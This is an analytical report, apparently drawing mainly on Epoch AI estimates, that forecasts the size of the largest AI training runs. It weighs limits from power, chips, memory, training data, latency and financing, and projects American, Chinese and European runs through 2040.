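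AI's power supply has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed in 2024. Under that assumption, North American AI capacity would have risen from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 6.5 gigawatts two years later. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the world total reached about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025, so the United States would have had 15 gigawatts even with only half of it.

Plans for single sites are also consistent with the forecast. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion campus to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Running all of them in 8-bit format for 100 days would give 2.2×10^28 FLOP, already above the bottom of the range for 2030. The 5-gigawatt campus would need 3.2 times Hyperion's computing capacity.

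The assumed fourfold gain in efficiency by 2030 still looks reasonable. A gigawatt can power about 590,000 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to match about 925,000 H100s. That is a gain of about 1.6×, so a further 2.5× is needed by 2030. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of leading AI chips improves by 40 per cent per year, and at that rate the remaining gain would take just under three years.

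A 300-day run is harder to justify. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, forecasts that runs will lengthen by only 10 to 20 per cent per year, because developers want to adopt new methods quickly. Starting from 100 days in 2025, that gives 160 to 250 days in 2030. The 5-gigawatt campus could then perform 1.1×10^29 to 1.8×10^29 FLOP in one run. The paper also projects that the largest runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030 if current trends continue, but it does not model in detail whether utilities could supply that much.

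### One run across many sites

Distributed training lets a developer draw power from several sites. In the simplest method, data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model. The model processes a batch of tokens before each update to its parameters. The sites split the batch, and each computes an update from its share. They then exchange and combine these updates so that every copy changes in the same way. Sites need to communicate only once per batch, but each exchange involves about as much data as the model itself.

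Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a 10-gigawatt example. It uses 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The one with the most to spare, Rock Springs in Maryland, runs only when local demand peaks and generates 2 per cent of what it could in a year. Data centres beside the 23 plants could house 51,000 racks of GB200s, or about 3.7 million chips, with a combined 8-bit speed of 2×10^22 FLOP/s. At 30 per cent utilisation, 100 days gives:

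(2×10^22) × 0.30 × (8.64×10^6) ≈ 5×10^28 FLOP

That is 100 times Grok 4's total. It is less than the 7.1×10^28 FLOP calculated for a campus with half the power, mainly because this example uses chips already on sale in 2025.

The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. At 1.1 billion tokens per batch, training takes about 1.8 million batches, so each must finish in about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for each exchange between sites, which would add at most five days to the run.

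A ring of optical fibre 4,800 kilometres long would connect the sites. A signal would take 0.024 seconds to travel around it. If each link carries 6 petabits (6×10^15 bits) per second, sending the adjustments would take roughly another 0.2 seconds, so the exchange would just fit in the time available. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, compared with about $150 billion for the racks.

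Google has already split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Both were far smaller than the example, and long links add points of failure and require more permits. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to build the largest single campuses they can, and to prefer linked sites only above about 10 gigawatts.

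Power is easier to find for smaller sites. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues (2025) that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if they cut their demand for 22 hours a year. That is more than seven times what the example needs, though a single developer would not get all of it.

### Can chipmakers keep up?

Advanced packaging is the process that joins an AI chip's logic circuits to its high-bandwidth memory. In 2024 Epoch AI expected packaging and memory to limit growth in chip production to between 30 and 100 per cent per year. It also expected each new chip to become faster, by 44 per cent per year. As with power, it assumed that one run could use about 26 per cent of the total. Its middle estimate gave that run 100 million H100-equivalents. In 8-bit format, at 40 per cent utilisation for 130 days, they could perform:

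(1×10^8) × (2×10^15) × 0.40 × (1.12×10^7) ≈ 9×10^29 FLOP

Packaging capacity has grown at about the top of the forecast range. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, which packages most of these chips, could process about 15,000 wafers (discs of silicon) a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. The market researcher TrendForce expects 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, according to techsoda in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. Capacity would then have about doubled each year on average over the three years, growing fastest in 2024.

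Memory has become the main shortage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the change to 2025 and expects the shortage to last through 2027. All three major suppliers have effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Memory's share of the component cost of a leading AI chip rose from about half at the start of 2024 to two-thirds by the end of 2025.

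Advanced logic could be the next supply limit. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's packaging and memory supply in 2025 but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic, so they can still outbid phone and computer makers for more. If AI's use of logic wafers doubled every year while total output grew by 20 per cent a year, AI would need nearly all of them by 2029. Doubling total computing capacity every year would take fewer wafers than this, because each generation of chips is faster.

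Despite these shortages, total output is on course to reach the 2024 estimate. For 100 million H100-equivalents to be 26 per cent of the world's stock, that stock must reach about 385 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, including roughly 13 million that year. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales of computing capacity are growing 2.5× per year. Even if growth slowed to 2× per year, cumulative sales would reach about 420 million by the end of 2029.

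### Will training data run out?

Epoch AI estimated that the searchable web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text once duplicates are removed, over 30 times as much as the largest known training dataset in 2024. To convert tokens into FLOP, it used the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. The rule says that a developer with a fixed compute budget gets the best model by using about 20 training tokens per parameter. Five hundred trillion tokens would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters:

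6 × (25×10^12) × (500×10^12) ≈ 7.5×10^28 FLOP

Images and video could add to this. The internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI guessed that each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens of text, which gives a total of about 440 trillion tokens, but plausible values run from 2 to 290 tokens each. It is also uncertain how much data survives quality filtering and how many times a model can usefully train on it. The final estimate of usable data therefore ranges from 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens.

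Under the Chinchilla rule, doubling the data also doubles the optimal number of parameters, so training compute rises with the square of the token count. FLOP counts therefore span a range of more than 2,500-fold when token counts span a 50-fold range.

Newer model designs tighten the data limit because they train on more tokens per active parameter. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, a mixture of experts, on about 650 tokens per active parameter, and the model in the 10-gigawatt example uses 500. At 500, all the text on the web would support a run of only 3×10^27 FLOP, little more than the largest American runs have probably used. The estimated range for the data limit would fall 25-fold, to between 2×10^27 and 6×10^30 FLOP. A developer could raise the limit by activating more parameters for each token, but the finished model would cost more to run.

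Developers can also get around the limit by training on data made by models, which Epoch AI left out of its 2024 range. This works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a model can write many versions of a program, and the developer keeps those that pass a set of tests.

Epoch AI also estimated how much compute it might take to generate such data. Suppose a model with N parameters generates the training data for a new model that will be trained with ten times as much compute. The new model has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters, so training it takes 6 × 3.2N ≈ 19N FLOP per token. The older model normally needs 2N FLOP to generate a token. Earlier research suggested that by reasoning step by step, it could match the quality of a model trained with ten times as much compute, but this would take ten times the usual FLOP per token, or 20N. Generating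 the data would therefore take about as much compute as training on it, which would double the project's total compute.

Developers have moved in this direction since 2024, as reinforcement learning has grown rapidly. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a 10-gigawatt cluster to go to reinforcement learning and synthetic data. The method has limits, since imperfect checks let bad examples through and models trained too heavily on their own output can get worse. But it gives developers a use for more FLOP even after they have used up the web's text. A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to cap the FLOP count by 2030, though it might reduce how much each extra FLOP improves the model.

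### How quickly can training steps follow one another?

A batch cannot begin until the previous one has updated the parameters, and within a batch the network's layers must be computed in order. Adding chips speeds up the arithmetic but cannot remove the small fixed delays in starting each calculation and passing on its results. In a server with eight chips, Epoch AI put these delays at 13.7 microseconds per matrix multiplication. A layer needs four multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so each batch takes at least about 110 microseconds per layer.

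Epoch AI rounded this up to 120 microseconds and assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the largest size that GPT-4 reportedly used. On those assumptions, the largest model that could finish training in nine months has 700 trillion parameters. The model would have roughly 900 layers, so each batch would take at least 0.11 seconds. Its 14 quadrillion training tokens would fill about 230 million batches, and the run would total 6×10^31 FLOP.

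In practice, a run of that size would have to split each multiplication across many servers, and signals take longer to travel between servers than within one. A delay of 400 microseconds per layer lowers the limit to 7×10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI's final range of 3×10^30 to 10^32 FLOP also allows for batch sizes that grow with the model.

Later research suggests that batches can grow much larger before further increases bring little benefit. Results from Bergsma and colleagues (2025) imply that this point is about 1.1 billion tokens for a dataset of 2,000 trillion tokens. That batch is 18 times the size assumed in 2024. Using the larger size in the simple calculation for a single server would raise the latency limit about a hundredfold, so latency is very unlikely to stop any run planned for 2030.

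### Why the tightest limit decides

A training run needs power, chips and data, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Suppose a developer has 100 million H100-equivalents but only 8 gigawatts of power. At the efficiency Epoch AI expected for 2030, running all the chips would take about 43 gigawatts, so the developer could run fewer than a fifth of them. Eight gigawatts for six months would allow 2×10^29 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's overall estimate, while the chips alone would have allowed 9×10^29.

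Because every input is uncertain, Epoch AI simulated many combinations of inputs and compared the resulting limits. Power was most likely to be the lowest limit, followed by chips. In some combinations another limit was lower, which reduces the overall estimate.

The most doubtful input is now the share of the world's chips that one run can use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute, and it used that for more than training. The industry divides its power about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If OpenAI does the same, its training gets about 4 per cent of the world total, far below the assumed 26 per cent. Four per cent of 420 million H100-equivalents is about 17 million, which could perform about 1.5×10^29 FLOP in 130 days.

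However, OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that if their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their combined share will double in two and a half years. The total supply looks larger than it did in 2024, but a single run will probably get a smaller share of it, so about 2×10^29 FLOP remains a reasonable estimate of the largest run that the physical supply will allow in 2030.

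### Which limit binds first, and where?

In the United States, chips look scarcer than power, the reverse of what Epoch AI expected for 2030. Memory suppliers have sold out, while several Epoch AI analysts argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats electricity as a more serious constraint. But it also cites industry data showing that over 80 gigawatts of American data centre capacity in development could open by 2030, whereas Epoch AI's 2024 calculation allowed for growth of only 50 gigawatts.

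Generating electricity is often easier than delivering it. In Texas, maximum solar output rose from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to 29.8 in September 2025, according to the magazine Works in Progress, but new transmission lines typically take about ten years. Even the highest-capacity American lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, so a 10-gigawatt data center campus would need more than one line or its own power plants.

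Power could become the tighter limit again by 2030. Even if every chip were as efficient as Epoch AI expects new chips in 2030 to be, 420 million H100-equivalents would need about 180 gigawatts, six times the world's AI power capacity at the end of 2025. To reach that level, utilities and developers would have to expand capacity by nearly 60 per cent every year.

China builds power plants quickly but cannot make or buy enough advanced chips. Its power companies installed over a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of generating capacity in the decade before Epoch AI's analysis, and some of its transmission lines carry more than 10 gigawatts. Training across linked sites matters more in Europe, where few single sites have enough power.

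The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Gulf states are using their energy and capital to attract developers, while grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly constrain building in the United States. OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates is due to have 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than Colossus 2 has now. An OpenAI run there would count as American, so a power shortage in the United States does not firmly limit the size of the largest American run.

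## Why might growth slow before it reaches those limits?

Physical supply would allow a run of about 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030. If the largest American run has now reached 1×10^27 to 2.5×10^27 FLOP, growth of 5× per year would reach that limit between August 2029 and March 2030. Growth will probably be slower. Part of the 5× came from longer runs, and part from leading laboratories taking a bigger share of the world's chips. Neither trend can continue for many more years. The rest of the growth depends on companies financing ever larger data centres and finishing them on time.

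### Why runs will stop getting longer

A developer with a fixed release date can train for longer by starting earlier, but this commits it to older methods and chips. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× per year and chip performance per dollar 1.35× per year, or about 4× per year combined. Each month of waiting therefore means that a dollar buys 12 per cent more effective training.

On these assumptions, the effective compute of a run that lasts T years is proportional to:

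T × 4.05^(−T)

A training run produces the best model when it lasts T = 1 ÷ ln(4.05) ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate. A longer run would use more FLOP, but a shorter one that started later would produce a better model. The 90 per cent interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Faster progress shortens the best run because it increases the benefit of starting later.

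The length of the largest runs has grown 1.4× per year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that it will reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, growth would come only from more chips and faster ones:

5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.6× per year

Over four years, growth of 5× per year multiplies training compute by 625, while growth of 3.6× per year multiplies it by about 168.

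Developers may stop lengthening their runs before they reach the calculated limit, because the last few months add little. In the formula above, a six-month run already gets 94 per cent of the maximum effective compute. Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, and Edelman, its head of data, said in a September 2025 podcast that a company can't start turning a model into a product until the main training ends, and that it doesn't want to wait long to find out how the model behaves. They considered three to six months reasonable. On Epoch AI's trend line, the largest runs passed six months in the spring of 2026, so growth from longer runs may already have ended.

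To keep training compute growing 5× per year with runs of fixed length, developers would have to add chips faster or link more clusters. They can add newly delivered chips to a run already under way, so a growing budget is no longer a strong reason to delay starting one.

### Bigger projects take longer to build

The time between planning a project and putting the finished model into use is called its lead time. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated how it rises with the amount a laboratory invests in compute:

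| What the laboratory needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre with a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

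From the first row to the last, investment rises by four orders of magnitude and lead time by four to five years. Epoch AI therefore estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead time. This estimate is rough, and later in the same analysis Epoch AI treats eight months as the expected increase and four months as plausible.

Long lead times could slow growth because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers were incredulous. Epoch AI expects investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, wait until the resulting models earn money, and then decide on the next. If each expansion takes longer to build, investors also wait longer to see whether the next is worth funding.

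Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing that dollar value 2.2× per year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Accumulating delays would push the date to about 2035, which implies that the dollar value would grow only about 1.5× per year on average. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49× per year, growth in computing capacity would fall from 3.3× to about 2.3× per year.

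So far, investors haven't waited. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple that of 2025, so its spending sped up when the analysis expected it to slow down. Anthropic has gone further, signing compute contracts worth roughly $800 billion, some of which run until 2036, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It can leave a few of them early, but most commit it to pay long before it knows what the next generation of models will earn. Negele and colleagues anticipated that competing laboratories might consider a step-by-step approach too slow.

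Construction delays are a better-supported reason to expect slower growth. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, and Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* reports that at least 47 large American projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and cites an estimate by Bernstein analysts that only about 35 per cent of planned American capacity is credible. According to The Week's *Data centers*, Goldman Sachs expects about half of planned capacity to be built in the near term because developers are short of workers, gas turbines, grid connections and permits.

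The leading laboratories may suffer less than these figures suggest, because first-time developers are building almost half of the American pipeline and many of their projects were doubtful from the start. But delays have also affected the largest companies. Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

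Lead times limit a laboratory's largest run only indirectly, because the laboratory can move chips from experiments to the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training of released models. Raising that share from 10 to 50 per cent would allow a run five times as large with no new chips. That would replace one year of growth at the old rate, but a laboratory could do it only once. Epoch AI expected such shifts to keep training compute growing at 5× a year for another year or two after 2025.

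### The laboratories' share of the world's chips

OpenAI's computing capacity grew roughly 4× per year, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's supply grew more slowly. Measured by computing capacity, quarterly chip sales grew roughly 6× in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100, but from 2024 onwards their growth slowed to about 2.5× per year. The world's total stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, but its growth should slow towards 2.5× per year as older chips become a small part of the total.

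OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI assumes growth of 4× per year for the two companies and 3× for the world, which would raise their combined share from 20 to about 80 per cent within five years. If the world's supply grew only 2.5× per year, they would reach 80 per cent in about three years, around the spring of 2029.

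Other large developers want the same chips, so the room for growth is smaller than these figures imply. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates for the five leading American laboratories at the end of 2025.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

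The five laboratories together had about 6.1 million AI chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but data centres need time to install new chips, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were working. The laboratories therefore used about 38 per cent of working capacity. If their combined capacity grew 4× per year, they would need every AI chip in the world by early 2028 with the world's stock growing 2.5× per year, or by the spring of 2029 with it growing 3×. Cloud customers, advertising systems and Chinese companies will not give up all their chips, so either the laboratories' growth has to slow sooner or world chip production has to speed up.

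Production could speed up only with far more spending. With chip performance per dollar improving 1.49× per year, spending must grow about 2.7× per year for new capacity to grow 4×. Epoch AI suggests spending on AI infrastructure could be around $1 trillion in 2027, nearly 1 per cent of world output. At 2.7× per year, it would exceed $7 trillion in 2029.

Even if spending stopped rising, the stock of chips would keep growing for several years, because each year's purchases would add to the chips already in use. If that stock grew slowly, a laboratory could also devote a larger share of it to its largest run. A supply limit would therefore probably bring growth closer to the world's 2.5×.

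### Can the companies keep paying?

Training costs have been rising 3.5× per year. At that rate, the cost of a single run would grow from about $2.9 billion in late 2026 to about $36 billion at the end of 2028 and $435 billion at the end of 2030.

The companies that build most of the data centres are increasing their spending much more slowly than training costs are growing. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole year. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about 1.6 times the four companies' total for 2026. If spending grows 1.6× to 1.84× per year and chips keep improving,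 the computing capacity these companies can buy will grow 2.4× to 2.7× per year. If training costs keep growing 3.5× per year, the largest run's share of this spending will roughly double every year.

The four companies are also running short of spare cash. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. They have turned to borrowing and, together with Microsoft and Oracle, issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell by more than a tenth after the third-quarter results. Alphabet still plans to spend significantly more in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*.

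OpenAI depends on investors for about half of what it spends, while Anthropic covers nearly all of its spending with revenue. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and lost $567 million.

According to its accounts, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27 per cent of that went to serving paying customers, and at least 66 per cent, or $5.93 billion, went to training, research and internal use. A final training run costing $2.9 billion would take about half of that $5.93 billion. Anthropic could afford it, but the run would displace many experiments. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. A run costing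 $36 billion would use nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's entire compute budget for 2026.

The rental cost of a run also understates the money needed, because someone has to buy the whole cluster first. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, therefore estimates purchase prices. It compares the 24,000 A100s used for GPT-4 with a site in Abilene, Texas, that was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips in 2026. Over the four years between the two, the speed of a leading training system grew 3.55× per year. The Abilene chips and buildings would cost $22 billion to $28 billion. If the price of a leading system kept rising 2.35× per year, it would reach about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

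According to the post, the 2028 system would be barely affordable, and the 2030 system would be unaffordable unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. The judgement about 2028 now looks too cautious, because SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027 alone, twice the price of the 2028 system.

Once spending stops growing, training compute can grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar improves, which the post estimates at 1.4× per year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold growth that the post projects for leading systems from 2022 to 2028 would take 22 years. Several readers thought this too pessimistic. One expected growth of about 1.56× per year, because chip production would keep expanding and Nvidia would have to accept lower profits. At that rate, which is still far below 5× per year, the next 2,000-fold increase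 would take 17 years.

OpenAI's internal spending forecast implies a slowdown at about the same time. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) converted the forecast into FLOP and found that the company's compute for research and training would grow at roughly the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Laboratories often revise such forecasts, so this one is better evidence of what OpenAI thought it could finance in 2025 than of what it will do.

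### Sevilla and Edelman's forecast

In their September 2025 conversation, Sevilla and Edelman expected growth in training compute to slow from 5× per year to between 2.5× and 3× within about two years, mainly because training runs would stop getting longer. They said the slowdown might take another year to appear in released models, because a company can take a long time to turn a training run into a product. They thought growth might already have fallen below 5×, since xAI appeared to have added less compute for Grok 4 than it had used for Grok 3.

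They nevertheless expected a run of 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade. The two forecasts are consistent. Growth of 2.5× per year from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP in July 2025 leads to about 7×10^28 by the end of 2030, and growth of 3× leads to 2×10^29. The estimated American record in December 2026 is 1×10^27 to 2.5×10^27 FLOP, and reaching 10^29 from there by the end of 2030 would take average growth of 2.5× to 3.2× per year.

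Their range is slightly lower than the 3.6× that remains of the 5× trend after removing the effect of longer runs. It is close to the 2.5× growth in the world's chip sales and to the 2.4× to 2.7× that the cloud companies' budgets allow. This makes 2.5× to 3× a better assumption for the years after 2027 than either 5× or 3.6×. A laboratory could still grow faster for a year or two by using more of its chips for one run. Sevilla and Edelman also saw this possibility, noting that xAI had trained Grok-3 on about 80,000 chips when its cluster had 100,000 to 200,000.

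### What could keep growth near 5×?

Faster construction would help the quickest company gain on its rivals more than it would raise growth for the whole industry. One fast project doesn't increase the supply of memory or chips, and the builders of the largest sites all depend on the same suppliers. Companies can sometimes build much faster than normal, as xAI did when it finished the first stage of Colossus in 122 days. Projects of that size typically take one to two years. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money, and robots might eventually speed up construction.

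A government could override the usual caution of investors. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, consider an American project that spends 0.8 per cent of national output, the share that NASA received at the peak of the Apollo programme. That is about $244 billion a year. If 80 per cent of the money went to hardware for three years, and chips improved 30 per cent per year per dollar, the project could buy a total speed of 1.7×10^22 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. In 8-bit format, which doubles the speed, 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation would give:

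(1.7×10^22) × 2 × 0.40 × (8.64×10^6) ≈ 1.2×10^29 FLOP

Berg and Ho also estimated that the government could obtain about 27 million H100-equivalents by pooling the Nvidia chips that American companies would buy anyway. They concluded overall that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would be possible by the end of 2027.

Berg and Ho's power estimate is probably too low. They calculated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity due in 2027. But they assumed that chips at 40 per cent utilisation draw 40 per cent of their full power, and chips still draw much of their power when they aren't doing useful arithmetic. Without that assumption, the project would need about 18 gigawatts. The team would also have to test its methods at intermediate sizes, which takes months regardless of funding. Berg and Ho acknowledge that these tests could delay the project,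 and that a war over Taiwan could prompt governments to start it but also cut off its supply of chips.

Private spending has since made government money less important. In 2026, the four cloud companies will spend about three times what the imagined project would have spent in a year. A government would now contribute mainly by pooling chips that rival companies own. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. That equals about a year of growth at the old rate, after which the project would face the same limits on supply.

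Revenue is the most realistic way to sustain fast growth. Anthropic earned 14 times as much in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025, while its compute bill rose less than fourfold, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. After the cost of serving customers, it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. A company in that position can expand without asking investors to wait for returns.

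If runs stop getting longer and chip performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49× per year, spending on the largest run must grow 3.4× per year for its compute to grow 5× per year. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster than 3.4× per year, and its largest run still costs little compared with its annual revenue, so the company could pay for such growth for several years. But if it kept dividing its compute between training, experiments and customers in the same proportions, spending on all its other compute would have to grow just as fast. Revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. To keep pace with that spending, it would have to reach about $2.6 trillion a year by late 2029, more than 2 per cent of world output.

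## What do the past trends imply for each region through 2040?

If growth slows as the evidence suggests, the largest American training run would use about 10^29 FLOP in 2030 and 10^31 in 2040. The largest Chinese run would use about 4×10^29 FLOP in 2040, and the largest European run about 7×10^28. Published regional forecasts mostly stop around 2030 and are given in chips or gigawatts rather than FLOP, so every regional total below is calculated from stated assumptions. The American figure for 2040 could easily be wrong by a factor of 40, and the Chinese one by a factor of more than 100.

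### Starting runs and past growth

| Region | Starting run (FLOP) | Date | Past growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5×10^26 | End of 2025 | 5× (4× to 6×) |
| China | 5×10^25 | End of 2026 | 2.9× |
| Europe | 2×10^25 | End of 2026 | No reliable figure (0.5× to 1.7×) |

All later figures are also for the end of the year. The American series starts a year earlier because the last record-holder with a published estimate is Grok 4, which held the record at the end of 2025. Growth of 5× would have brought the record to 2.5×10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, the top of the estimated range of 1×10^27 to 2.5×10^27.

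Recent statements from Anthropic give reason to doubt a figure that high. On 4 December 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them much less, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). They include models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, gave the same figure while arguing against an OpenAI proposal for an industry speed limit (IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post by backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

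A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 33,000 H100-equivalents, under 3 per cent of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic chose to train most of its models on far less compute than it could have used.

However, "most" may not include the largest models. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3×10^26 FLOP. He expects a run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027 to take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP, a quarter of his earlier guess. If he is right and no other company has secretly done a larger run, Grok 4's training run is still the largest and the projected figure for 2026 is five times too high.

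If the 2026 figure is five times too high and the later growth rates are right, the 2040 figure will also be five times too high. Errors in the growth rate compound, so they matter much more by 2040.

### What if past growth continued unchanged?

The simplest projection multiplies the starting run by the same factor every year. For the United States in 2040, that gives:

(5×10^26) × 5^15 ≈ 1.5×10^37 FLOP

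| Region | Growth per year | 2026 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5× | 2.5×10^27 | 1.6×10^30 | 4.9×10^33 | 1.5×10^37 |
| China | 2.9× | 5×10^25 | 3.5×10^27 | 7×10^29 | 1.5×10^32 |
| Europe, top of the fitted interval | 1.7× | 2×10^25 | 1.7×10^26 | 2.4×10^27 | 3.4×10^28 |
| Europe, no growth | 1× | 2×10^25 | 2×10^25 | 2×10^25 | 2×10^25 |

Europe's fitted trend slopes slightly downwards, but a record can't fall, so the last row assumes no growth.

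The American projection fails as early as 2030, when it is eight times the 2×10^29 FLOP that physical supply will probably allow. Its cost soon becomes impossible as well. Training costs have grown 3.5× per year. Suppose that the record run of 2025 cost $500 million, close to the estimate for Grok 4, and that this trend continues:

($5×10^8) × 3.5^15 ≈ $7×10^16

To compare that with world output, we assume that output was $115 trillion in 2025 and grows 3 per cent per year after inflation. The $115 trillion figure is consistent with Epoch AI's description of $13 trillion as over 10 per cent of world output.

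| End of year | Cost of the largest run | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $500 million | 0.0004% |
| 2028 | $21 billion | 0.02% |
| 2030 | $260 billion | 0.2% |
| 2031 | $920 billion | 0.7% |
| 2032 | $3.2 trillion | 2.3% |
| 2035 | $138 trillion | 89% |
| 2040 | $72,000 trillion | 40,000% |

If past trends continued, a single training run in 2040 would cost 400 times the world's annual output. The cost of the largest run would pass 1 per cent of world output in the spring of 2032, or in November 2031 if the projection starts from Grok 4's release in July 2025. One per cent is an arbitrary limit but a generous one, since the Apollo programme at its peak took 0.8 per cent of American output alone. The choice of limit has little effect on the date, because costs growing 3.5× per year would pass 2 per cent only seven months later.

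The largest American run would need all of the country's chips by about the same date. Training Grok 4 took as many FLOP as 1.2 per cent of the chips that the United States had at the end of 2025 could perform in 100 days. If the largest run grew 5× per year and the stock of chips 2.5×, that share would double every year and reach 100 per cent in 2032.

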